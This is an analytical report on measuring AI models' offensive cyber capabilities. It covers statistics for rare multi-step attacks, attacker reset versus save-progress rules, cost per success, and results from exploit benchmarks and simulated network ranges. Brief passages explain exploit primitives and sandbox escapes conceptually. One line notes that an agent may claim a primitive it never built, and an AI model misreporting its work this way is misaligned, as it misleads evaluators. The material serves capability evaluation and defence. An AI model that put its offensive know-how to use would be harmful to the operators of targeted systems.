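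Importance sampling uses samples from one distribution to learn about another by multiplying each sample by a weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p is the chance of x in the distribution of interest and q is its chance in the one sampled. In expert best-of-N, the evaluator samples steps that an expert chose to learn about the steps the model would take alone. Where nearly every candidate is useful, the expert changes almost nothing, so the right weight is close to 1. The method's weight is never more than 1/2, so every easy step at least halves the estimate. In principle, a weight can also be too high. If one candidate in sixteen is useful and happens to rank first, it gets a weight of 1/2 even though the model would choose it far less often. In the test, the underestimates outweighed the overestimates.

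Recalibrating the scale would not help. Højmark and colleagues imagine an easy task to which someone keeps adding trivial steps, such as printing a greeting after fixing a bug. Each step adds one bit and barely changes the real chance of success, so the easy task eventually has the same bit count as a hard one, and no formula can convert that count into the right chance for both. Bits also measure remaining work poorly. An expert uses about as many bits to approve eight obvious steps as to pick out the one good idea ranked last among sixteen.

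Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators borrow from the statistics of rare events, and researchers have since begun to do so for language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where a rare harmful output is more common and then corrects for the change. According to the paper, the correction can become extremely large, and the estimate can collapse, if the substitute distribution seldom produces the kinds of harmful output that the original model would. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating how likely it is. This work estimates the chance of particular outputs from a model, and evaluators would still have to extend it to attacks that take hundreds of actions.

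### What a failed attempt costs the attacker

Both of Phuong and colleagues' methods estimate the chance that one run succeeds. An attacker can try many times, and then the danger also depends on how much each failure undoes. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work this out for a chain of k milestones. Each try at a single milestone uses up one of B attempts and succeeds with chance p. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the start. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt. When success is rare and B is large, the chance of completing the chain is approximately

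full reset: B × pᵏ

full retention: (B × p)ᵏ / k!

where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Under reset, the agent needs k successes in a row, and such a streak can begin at roughly B different points, each with chance pᵏ. Under retention, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to place them.

For four milestones, a 1% chance at each and 20 attempts, the formulas put the chance of completion at 2 in 10 million under reset and 670 in 10 million under retention. The formulas are approximations and are inexact for so few attempts. A full calculation gives 1.7 in 10 million under reset and 430 in 10 million under retention. Retention therefore makes completion about 250 times as likely, and this ratio grows with more attempts.

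| Attempts (four milestones, 1% chance at each) | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 20 | 1.7 in ten million | 4.3 in 100,000 |
| 200 | 2 in a million | 14 in 100 |

With four attempts, the two rules give the same estimate, because the agent must succeed on every one. With 200, the same model either poses no practical threat or succeeds one time in seven, depending on the rule.

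Many tasks fall in between, with a few checkpoints. One checkpoint after the second of the four milestones raises the chance in 20 attempts to at most 1.5 in a million, about nine times the figure for full reset. The chance of completion depends mostly on the longest stretch that the agent has to get through without a failure. At a 1% chance per milestone, a stretch of one milestone takes 100 attempts on average, a stretch of two about 10,000 and a stretch of four about 100 million. An attacker with a large budget will therefore almost certainly get through the short stretches but may still fail on the longest one.

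An agent's operator can sometimes create the checkpoints. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to collect successful examples for training agents to use ordinary computer programs. The method splits a long task into milestones, saves the agent's workspace and memory whenever the agent passes one, and starts later attempts from the saved copy. Somebody developing an exploit against their own copy of a program could do the same. An intruder in somebody else's network can save the agent's notes but cannot restore the network to an earlier state.

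### What forty failures rule out

Evaluators often see every run fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet and ask how many attacker attempts it can give assurance about. In their example, Phuong and colleagues tested two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Each model failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, for a total of forty failures per model. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete run would succeed.

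Forty failures do not show that the chance at each milestone is zero. An agent with an 8.8% chance at every milestone would still fail forty times in a row one time in forty, so an evaluator who wants 97.5% confidence has to allow for an agent that good. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts such an agent could make before its chance of completing the chain passed 1%. The limit is 169 attempts under full reset by a simple formula, or 185 by a computer-assisted calculation, but only 10 under full retention. These limits count attempts at single milestones. Counted in complete runs that each start afresh, the limit is 166.

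An evaluator can extend the guarantee by testing more, but the number of tests needed depends heavily on the reset rule. For a four-milestone task, showing that the risk stays within one in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failures with no successes under full reset, and about 16 million under full retention. The number of tests grows with the fourth root of the number of attacker attempts under reset, but in proportion to it under retention. If an attacker can save progress, a realistic number of tests with no successes can therefore cover only a small number of attempts. For rare risks and many attacker attempts, the most efficient plan divides the tests evenly among the milestones in the longest stretches without a checkpoint and runs almost none on the rest.

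All of these numbers assume that the agent's chance at each milestone in real use, whatever has happened before, is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. The tests do not check this assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list several ways it can fail. The agent might learn from its earlier attempts, or reach a more favourable state than the one the evaluator prepared. Attempts might also share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns something about the set-up makes every attempt succeed, and in the other 99% every attempt fails. The pass rate at each of two milestones is then 1%, so the formula for two attempts gives a one in 10,000 chance of completion, but the real chance is one in 100. Forecasters underestimate the chance in the same way when they average over strong and weak attackers before multiplying.

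The model also assumes there is only one route to the goal, which proved false in Højmark and colleagues' test. Forty failures on the planned route are no evidence about any other route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that the main danger is that readers will take their results as unconditional claims of safety. A defender who responds to failures is less of a problem for the model. If the defender only makes each later attempt harder, the calculated limit still holds but is higher than necessary.

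### Expected cost per success

A cheap model with a low success rate can still be dangerous if its operator can keep running it. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025) proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
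|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a flawed application of cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and using an already public flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many attackers can afford a few hundred dollars.

Irregular sells evaluations. Kovacs reports in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* that the company claims millions of dollars in annual revenue and says it works with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI (2026) names it as an external testing partner. A metric that makes low success rates look important also gives customers a reason to buy more and longer tests. The division is easy to check, but the success rate used in it is uncertain. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce the 4.16% rate.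 If that was the result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

The expected cost is also an average. At a 1.7% success rate, an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need about 175 runs, which would cost roughly $670.

The estimate also depends on how long the runs are allowed to be. Successful runs in the table cost less than average because the agent stops once it reaches the goal, while many failures continue to the limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that the cost per success on difficult challenges first falls and then rises as evaluators allow longer runs. Very short runs almost never succeed, and very long ones mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is the fairest estimate of what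 a competent attacker would pay.

AISI also found that recent models solve more hacking tasks when they can use many more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10. AISI cautions that it tested only hacking tasks, and that results from METR suggest the gains may not carry over to all software engineering.

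If a model never succeeds at a task, an evaluator can't report a cost per success but can still use the money spent to set a lower limit on it. After n failures in a row, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the amount spent. If a model fails a task after $10,000 of attempts, an attacker with the same set-up would therefore have to spend more than about $3,300 on average to succeed. If the evaluator gave up after $2, the lower limit is 67 cents. Irregular, which contrasts the same two sums, and Heelan both ask for spending on unsolved tasks to be public, including spending on human help.

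The reset rule affects cost as well as probability. Irregular's figure assumes that every run starts from the beginning. If an attacker can save progress, the costs of the milestones add up instead of multiplying. If each of four milestones has a 1% chance of success and each attempt costs a dollar, completion costs about $400 on average when progress is saved and about $101 million when every failure sends the attacker back to the start. An evaluator who restarts the agent after every failure could therefore report a prohibitive cost for an attack that an operator who saves progress could afford.

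Irregular says its metric fits attackers with modest means who can choose among many targets, try again after a failure and face few consequences if someone notices. Defenders have to pick out real attacks from many failed attempts and ordinary traffic, and watching everything may cost them more than the attacks cost the attacker. Ransomware gangs that attack whichever victims they can break into are an example.

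Cost per success is a poor measure when a skilled group, often working for a state, wants to break into one particular system and must avoid being noticed. A failed attempt can bring legal or political trouble and, as with the unreliable exploits that Hawkes describes, can alert the defenders and close the way in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds a defender that reacts to attacks on a simulated network. The defender is an AI agent that watches for signs such as failed logins and network scans, and can respond by blocking traffic, changing passwords, cutting off infected machines or setting up decoys. Each failure against such a defender can make the next attempt harder, so a cost per success measured without one is too low. The number of attempts also matters more than their price. An attacker who gets three tries before being shut out, each with a 4.16% chance, succeeds about 12% of the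 time, even if a fourth try would have cost only $40.

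## Software exploits: the steps between a crash and control

Someone writing an exploit can practise on a private copy of the target program and keep every piece that works, so partial progress should be worth more than in a live break-in. How much more depends on how far a crash is from control of the program.

### Crashes and primitives

A program crashes when a flaw makes it use memory in a way the system forbids. The crash shows that input can make the program break its own rules, but whoever caused it did not choose what happened next. To take control, an attacker has to make the program read or change specific memory reliably, without crashing it, and then run the attacker's own instructions. Along the way, the attacker gains reusable abilities called primitives, which Hawkes distinguishes from bugs.

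Defences add steps between a crash and control. Operating systems randomise where a program's parts sit in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can change memory still has to find the useful parts. Browsers confine their JavaScript engine's data to a region of memory called the engine's sandbox, and a primitive, such as the ability to write to memory, may work only inside it. An attacker therefore usually needs several primitives, and one alone may be useless.

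*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that someone on another machine could trigger. In several thousand scans, it never turned one into a working remote exploit, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did write exploits for a person who already has an ordinary account on the machine, in nearly a dozen cases by joining two, three or four flaws that each supplied one ability. For example, a flaw that only reveals memory is of little use to an attacker by itself, but becomes very useful when combined with one that changes memory.

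Some crashes may never become working exploits. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to exploit. In a program that hosts virtual machines, it found a way to write outside the permitted area of memory but could not produce a working exploit.

Specialists can also overestimate how much work remains to exploit a flaw. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system after reading the source code, because a standard protection should have blocked the attack. Only an attempt to exploit the flaw showed that the protection did not apply. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Seunghyun Lee, co-creator of ExploitBench, on a browser flaw. Lee says he and the developer of an existing exploit had discussed a plan of attack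 and "quickly dismissed" it as too complex, but Mythos Preview then carried it out.

### Where models stop on ExploitBench

ExploitBench measures how far models get from a crash toward control. Lee and Brumley collected 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the repair, but no example of an attack. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Each model attempted each flaw three times, and the headline results count a mark if the model earned it in any run.

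The sixteen marks fall into five tiers, with tier 1 the highest. Programs check all of them. To see whether an agent has triggered the flaw, the grader runs the submission on the flawed and repaired versions and compares the results. To test a primitive, it plants a random value in memory and checks whether the submission can retrieve it. Lee and Brumley avoided an AI judge because its verdicts depend on which model does the judging, and because an agent may claim a primitive it has not built.

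The grader runs each test three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. In the main set of 615 runs, this rule denied credit to 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address. An exploit that works two times in three also gets no credit, though it could still be useful to an attacker with many targets.

The table shows how many flaws Mythos Preview took to each tier, and the combined count for eight publicly available models. Eight models and 41 flaws make 328 model-flaw pairs.

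| Tier | What the agent has to show | Marks | Mythos Preview (of 41) | Eight public models (of 328) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It reached the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 322 |
| 4 | It triggered the flaw, for instance by a crash | 3 | 37 | 135 |
| 3 | It built primitives inside the engine's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 54 |
| 2 | It built primitives that work outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | It redirected the program's execution | 1 | 18 | 1 |
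| 1 | It ran its own code | 1 | 18 | 0 |

Among the public models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 triggered some flaws but rarely or never built a primitive. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each built primitives on 10 to 16 flaws, but only GPT-5.5 got any of them to work outside the sandbox.

Counts at the lower tiers did not distinguish these models from one that could complete an exploit. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws, almost three quarters as many as Mythos Preview, but ran its own code on none of them, while Mythos Preview did so on 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives on more flaws than any other public model but never escaped the sandbox. The sandbox also stopped Mythos Preview more often than any other step. Mythos Preview built primitives on 35 flaws and escaped the sandbox on 21, so it failed at that step about 40% of the time. Lee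 and Brumley write that it met no boundary inside the ladder, but they count only those 21 flaws.

An exploit does not always require a crash. Flaws in V8's compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine instructions, seldom cause a crash, because the compiler silently produces wrong instructions. In the log for one flaw that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it built its first primitives before it earned the mark for a crash. An evaluator who assumed that a crash had to come first would have missed this route, just as milestone estimates missed runs that solved a task out of order.

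The gap between models looks smaller in average marks than in the number of flaws they take to tier 1, the top tier. On Lee and Brumley's public leaderboard on 18 May 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 marks, 1.8 times the 5.51 averaged by GPT-5.5, which was run in OpenAI's own tool. Mythos Preview was credited with tier 1 on 21 flaws, about ten times as many as GPT-5.5, which was credited with two. Tiers 5 and 4 together carry five marks, so an agent that caused a crash on every flaw but got no further could score 31%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, plots average marks as its measure for ExploitBench.

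An agent that earns full marks is still some way from carrying out an attack. According to Cheng and colleagues, running code at tier 1 is like taking over one browser tab, with further defences protecting the rest of the computer. Lee and Brumley leave out turning an exploit into a usable payload, evading security software and coping with an unknown version of the browser. The agents are also given the fix for the flaw. Attackers often have the fix too, and can still use the flaw because many organisations are slow to install updates. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that already have a fix.

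The cost was modest for a capable attacker. Mythos Preview's runs averaged $204 each, so its 123 runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited to run its own code. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw against a deployed version of V8.

Accounts of Anthropic's role in these measurements differ. Cheng and colleagues, who work at the company, say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and that the benchmark's designers then verified the results. Lee and Brumley say that Anthropic supplied computing credits and had no involvement in the measurements. Their grading code and the public models' transcripts are open to inspection, but Mythos Preview's transcripts are not.

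### Coaching during the run

People who pick up an unfinished exploit bring persistence and expertise. ExploitBench tests only the effect of persistence, in a second set of runs with automatic coaching. An agent that goes fifty turns without submitting anything gets a request to submit whatever it has. After using 75% of its turns, an agent gets a message with the number remaining and a suggestion to concentrate on the highest ability still in reach. An agent that stops early gets a request to continue. None of the messages contains a technical hint.

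| Model | Primitives inside the sandbox, uncoached → coached | Primitives outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

GPT-5.5 could already reach one stage on some flaws without coaching, and coaching helped it reach that stage on nine more. No public model finished an exploit with its help. Gemini did worse with coaching, but about three times as many connections to the model also failed, so its decline may be weak evidence about the effect of coaching.

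Mythos Preview's drop from 18 flaws without coaching to 16 with it is probably due to chance. Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws on which it ran its own code in at least one arm. If those totals come from the same runs, it succeeded on 13 flaws in both arms, on five only without coaching and on three only with it. Doubling the number of runs therefore revealed more exploitable flaws than any coaching message did.

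This arm is a weak stand-in for a skilled helper, who would contribute the idea for getting out of the sandbox. Two cases from Carlini and colleagues suggest that such a helper can make a large difference. In one, a security company got Claude Opus 4.6, a public model from February 2026, to produce a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance. The model would presumably have failed a pass-fail test on its own. In the other, Anthropic's researchers took a browser exploit that Mythos Preview had partly built and worked with the model to extend it until a visit to a web page was enough to give an attacker access to the core of the operating system. These are only two cases, both with expert helpers, and the FreeBSD flaw had unusually few defences in its way.

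### Anthropic's crash ladder and the Firefox test

In Anthropic's own test, models look for unknown flaws instead of starting from chosen ones. Anthropic runs each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash the model produces. Tier 1 is a basic crash and tier 5 is full control over what the program does next, the reverse of ExploitBench's numbering.

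Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Neither gained full control of a program. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and full control of ten separate, fully patched programs. It caused two to four times as many crashes at tiers 1 and 2 as each older model, depending on whether the older models' tier 1 counts already include their tier 2 crashes.

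Even Mythos Preview turned only about one crash in sixty into full control on Anthropic's ladder, but on ExploitBench it gained full control with 18 of the 37 flaws it triggered. The difference comes largely from the choice of flaws. Lee and Brumley took ExploitBench's flaws from a public list of V8 exploits and gave the model three long runs at each. Anthropic's ladder includes whatever crash a single run turns up, including many that perhaps nobody could exploit. An evaluator can't apply the rate from one set of flaws to another.

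The Firefox test covers only the step after the crash. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all fixed in Firefox 148. When Anthropic asked it to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In 29 further attempts it gained control of a register, a small store inside the processor. This is an advanced stage, but not a finished exploit.

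*Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter of Mythos Preview's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), describes the test as 250 attempts, five on each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 successes come from those attempts, the model succeeded 72% of the time. The same chapter reports results on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents only have to reproduce a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, up from 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Success at causing a crash grew by about a quarter between the two models, while the number of working exploits grew about ninety times.

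These exploits worked on a stripped-down copy of Firefox. Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that it lacked the barrier separating a browser tab from the rest of the computer, along with other defences. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, and several may have used the same flaw. The test therefore measures a large change in one ability and does not show 181 ways to attack Firefox users.

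### ExploitGym and the choice of finish line

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) scores the step from triggering a flaw to exploiting it as pass or fail. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a program, a flaw and an input that triggers the flaw, which the agent has to extend into a working exploit. The tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. To pass, the agent has to run code that the program's security should block and use it to read a secret value. An AI judge then decides whether the agent exploited the intended flaw.

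Mythos Preview passed 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 passed 120 (13%). Cheng and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 passed 15. The tests had a two-hour limit and several common defences were switched off, but *ExploitGym* also reports some success with widely used defences on.

The benchmark counts a success only when the agent uses the intended flaw. Counting every capture of the secret value, whatever the flaw, raises Mythos Preview's total from 157 to 226 and Opus 4.6's from 15 to 36. The restriction makes sense for a benchmark that measures work on a particular flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the higher counts better reflect the danger.

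GPT-5.5 looked nearly as strong as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and far weaker on ExploitBench. Much of this difference comes from how each benchmark defines success. ExploitGym's default setting turns off the V8 sandbox, and Lee and Brumley treat a success under that setting as roughly equal to tier 3 on ExploitBench. The same work therefore counts as a complete exploit on ExploitGym, which is pass-fail, but as partial progress on ExploitBench, which is graded. The two models are much closer at tier 3 than at tier 1.

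Interpreting a pass-fail result requires knowing which defences were on during the test. If a model passes with the sandbox off, an attacker still has to find or buy a sandbox escape before the exploit is of any use against an ordinary browser.

### How long the stall lasted

The crash counts of early 2026 overstated the danger that models posed on their own at the time. Opus 4.6 caused hundreds of crashes but almost never got from a crash to control. In March, Anthropic still described it as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". An evaluator would have been right to argue that its unfinished work was of little use to an attacker without exploit skills.

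That reassurance lasted about a month, until the next model, Mythos Preview, appeared on 7 April. In the Firefox test, it built exploits from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found but mostly failed to exploit. Anyone who had saved those crashes and then gained access to Mythos Preview could have built working exploits too, though these exploits would have worked only against people who had not yet updated their browser.

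Neither kind of score gave good warning of the jump, since two exploits in several hundred attempts and a single tier 3 crash both suggested the model had barely started. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for exploitation, and they attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a forecast based on exploit milestones alone would leave out the main cause. The ladders did show which step a stronger model would have to take, and Lee and Brumley regarded the gap between public models and Mythos Preview as a sign of what public models would do next.

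Later results support them. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. On 1 September, less than four months after ExploitBench came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rated the model's cyber ability Critical, the top level of its own risk scale. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also covers Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's public model from July.

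| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 older flaws) | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
| 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | not given |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.0% |

The perfect score may partly reflect the model's recall of published material. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that accounts of the older flaws are public, and they do not claim to have ruled out recall, although their grader rejects exploits copied with fixed addresses. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs for a few Linux flaws. OpenAI assembled the newer set because of this concern.

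Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. Agents in the newer test had to run their own code, partly in official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI says some of the flaws may not allow this. The older scores may be average shares of marks, the measure that Epoch AI plots, in which case a high percentage can include many unfinished exploits. OpenAI also says the 300-turn limit held GPT-5.6 Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. By that comparison, Astra was about 3.4 times as successful as Sol, not seven times. On ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own models, but says this made little difference.

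### Heelan's case for buying the remaining steps

Heelan's January 2026 experiment, which predates these benchmarks, suggests why a stall can end quickly. He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in the JavaScript interpreter QuickJS and set six scenarios with different defences and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. He ran each agent ten times with a cap of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 for Opus 4.5. Most scenarios took less than an hour. The hardest took 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other agents running alongside it.

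From this he argues that exploit writing is becoming industrial, meaning that the number of tokens a group can buy, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will limit what it can do. This requires an agent that can search for a solution without human help and check each attempt automatically, and exploit writing allows both. On this view, when a model that can already search sensibly produces a partial result, finding the missing steps should mostly take more money.

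Lee and Brumley interpret their own results differently. The public models that stalled on V8 had widely varying numbers of turns left, so a lack of budget does not seem to have stopped them. The two findings are consistent if, as Heelan says, a larger budget helps only once a model has some basic ability to interpret what it sees and choose a useful next move. Heelan also warned that success on QuickJS did not prove success on the engines in Chrome and Firefox, which have about ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex. The public models of May were perhaps below the level needed for V8, so extra turns did not help them. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been above it, since loosening the limit doubled its score on the newer flaws.

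If a run is still gaining marks when its budget runs out, that suggests more money would finish the exploit. A run that stops early or repeats the same failure suggests that finishing the exploit will take a better model or a person with the missing idea.

Carlini and colleagues partly provide the public tests on hard targets that Heelan wanted. They report about a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system for under $20,000, and the several thousand scans of Linux that yielded no remote exploit. The model had already escaped the sandbox in a browser engine, but it still failed against another well-defended target.

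Heelan doubts that the same reasoning applies to a whole intrusion, because an intruder has to search inside a live network, where one wrong action can end the operation no matter how many tokens are left. He suggests watching companies that sell AI agents to run other firms' production systems, where a single mistake, such as deleting the main database, is just as final. If those agents can work without supervision, he thinks the same models could probably handle much of an intrusion.

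## Simulated network attacks: steps completed and full completions

Breaking into a company usually takes more than one exploit. The intruder has to map the network, collect passwords and move from machine to machine, and each step depends on earlier ones. Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test these skills one at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines with deliberate weaknesses. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and barely represented defenders watching the network.

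### The Last Ones

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Agents start with access to the network, so the range does not test how an attacker gets in. AISI lets each attempt use up to 100 million tokens and reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of full completions.

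The table includes two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose parameters anyone can download. The July figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The figure for Opus 4.5 is an inference. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11 in the joint assessment.

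| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | Average steps in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 11 | 0 | about 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 |
| Strongest US models (as of July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | about 22 |

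The last column is calculated from the other two. Mythos Preview's ten attempts covered about 220 steps, and the three full completions account for 96 of them, which leaves an average of about 18 steps for each of the other seven. Its failed attempts therefore got only slightly further than those of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's overall average was six steps higher than Opus 4.6's, and about four of those six steps came from the three full completions. Most of that month's rise in the graded score thus came from the same completions that raised the pass-fail score.

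Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a completion rate. A model that finishes one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and Opus 4.6's average was only one step lower than Kimi K3's. Opus 4.6's zero completions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, so it may already have been able to finish occasionally without AISI seeing it do so.

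The May results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) need the same caution. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as theirs (3 versus 6) would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The later version also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had solved that range before. By July, four closed models had finished The Last Ones.

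### How much warning the average gave

Until April 2026, every model scored zero on a pass-fail measure, including GPT-4o, whose progress flattened out early according to The Decoder, and Opus 4.6, which got through half of the attack. The average number of steps completed distinguished the two and showed that models were improving quickly.

The average number of steps completed was a poor guide to when a model would first finish the attack. The average rose by about five steps in the three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Extending that trend in February would have predicted an average of 19 steps in April and all 32 around the end of the year. The April average was 22, slightly above the forecast, but the first full completions also came that month, seven or eight months before the projected average would have reached 32.

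An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, so the risk can be real before the average attempt finishes. AISI also plots the range from the worst attempt to the best, and the best attempt is a better early sign than the average. Even the best attempt may give little warning if one hard step stops most attempts, because the first model to get past that step may complete all the remaining steps.

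A similar jump appeared earlier in shorter tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports results on private challenges that the company sorts into easy, medium and hard. The hard ones require skills such as combining several flaws into one attack or working out an undocumented network protocol. Success on them stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn, while success on easy and medium challenges had climbed steadily over 18 months. That steady climb showed that models were improving, but it could not be used to predict when success on the hard challenges would start to rise.

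Part of that jump came from the test set-up. Irregular averaged the success rates of the best models available at each date, and it changed the software around the models between dates. It credits the gain to better tooling as well as better reasoning and training data. Irregular keeps the challenges private, so outsiders cannot check them, but models are also less likely to have seen them in training.

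At the time, Irregular thought that models were still far from able to carry out a whole intrusion. They could write correct commands and interpret the output, but they lost track of the network, drifted from the plan and could not find another approach when one failed. The company warned against assuming that these weaknesses would last. Within about six months, Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, though the network was undefended.

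### Where the evaluator stops paying

Both scores depend on how many tokens an agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions, even for Mythos Preview.

AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only 10 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 attempts at that budget and only five at 100 million. These models' zero full completions are therefore weaker evidence of inability than Opus 4.6's zero in ten attempts at 100 million. The token limit probably didn't hold GPT-4o back, since its progress had flattened well before that point. Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to gain more beyond that, so its average of 22 steps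 is a lower bound.

On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, success grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million, which is about five points for each of the four to five doublings. Each doubling adds as many tokens as the whole previous budget, so later gains take many more tokens than early ones.

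Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared the cheapest successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person needs, using its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, and fitted

tokens = c × (human hours)ᵇ

where c is a constant and b lies between about 0.7 and 1. A 20-hour attack should then need 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which takes millions. That fits the threshold of 30 million on The Last Ones. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for danger. The fit is loose, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

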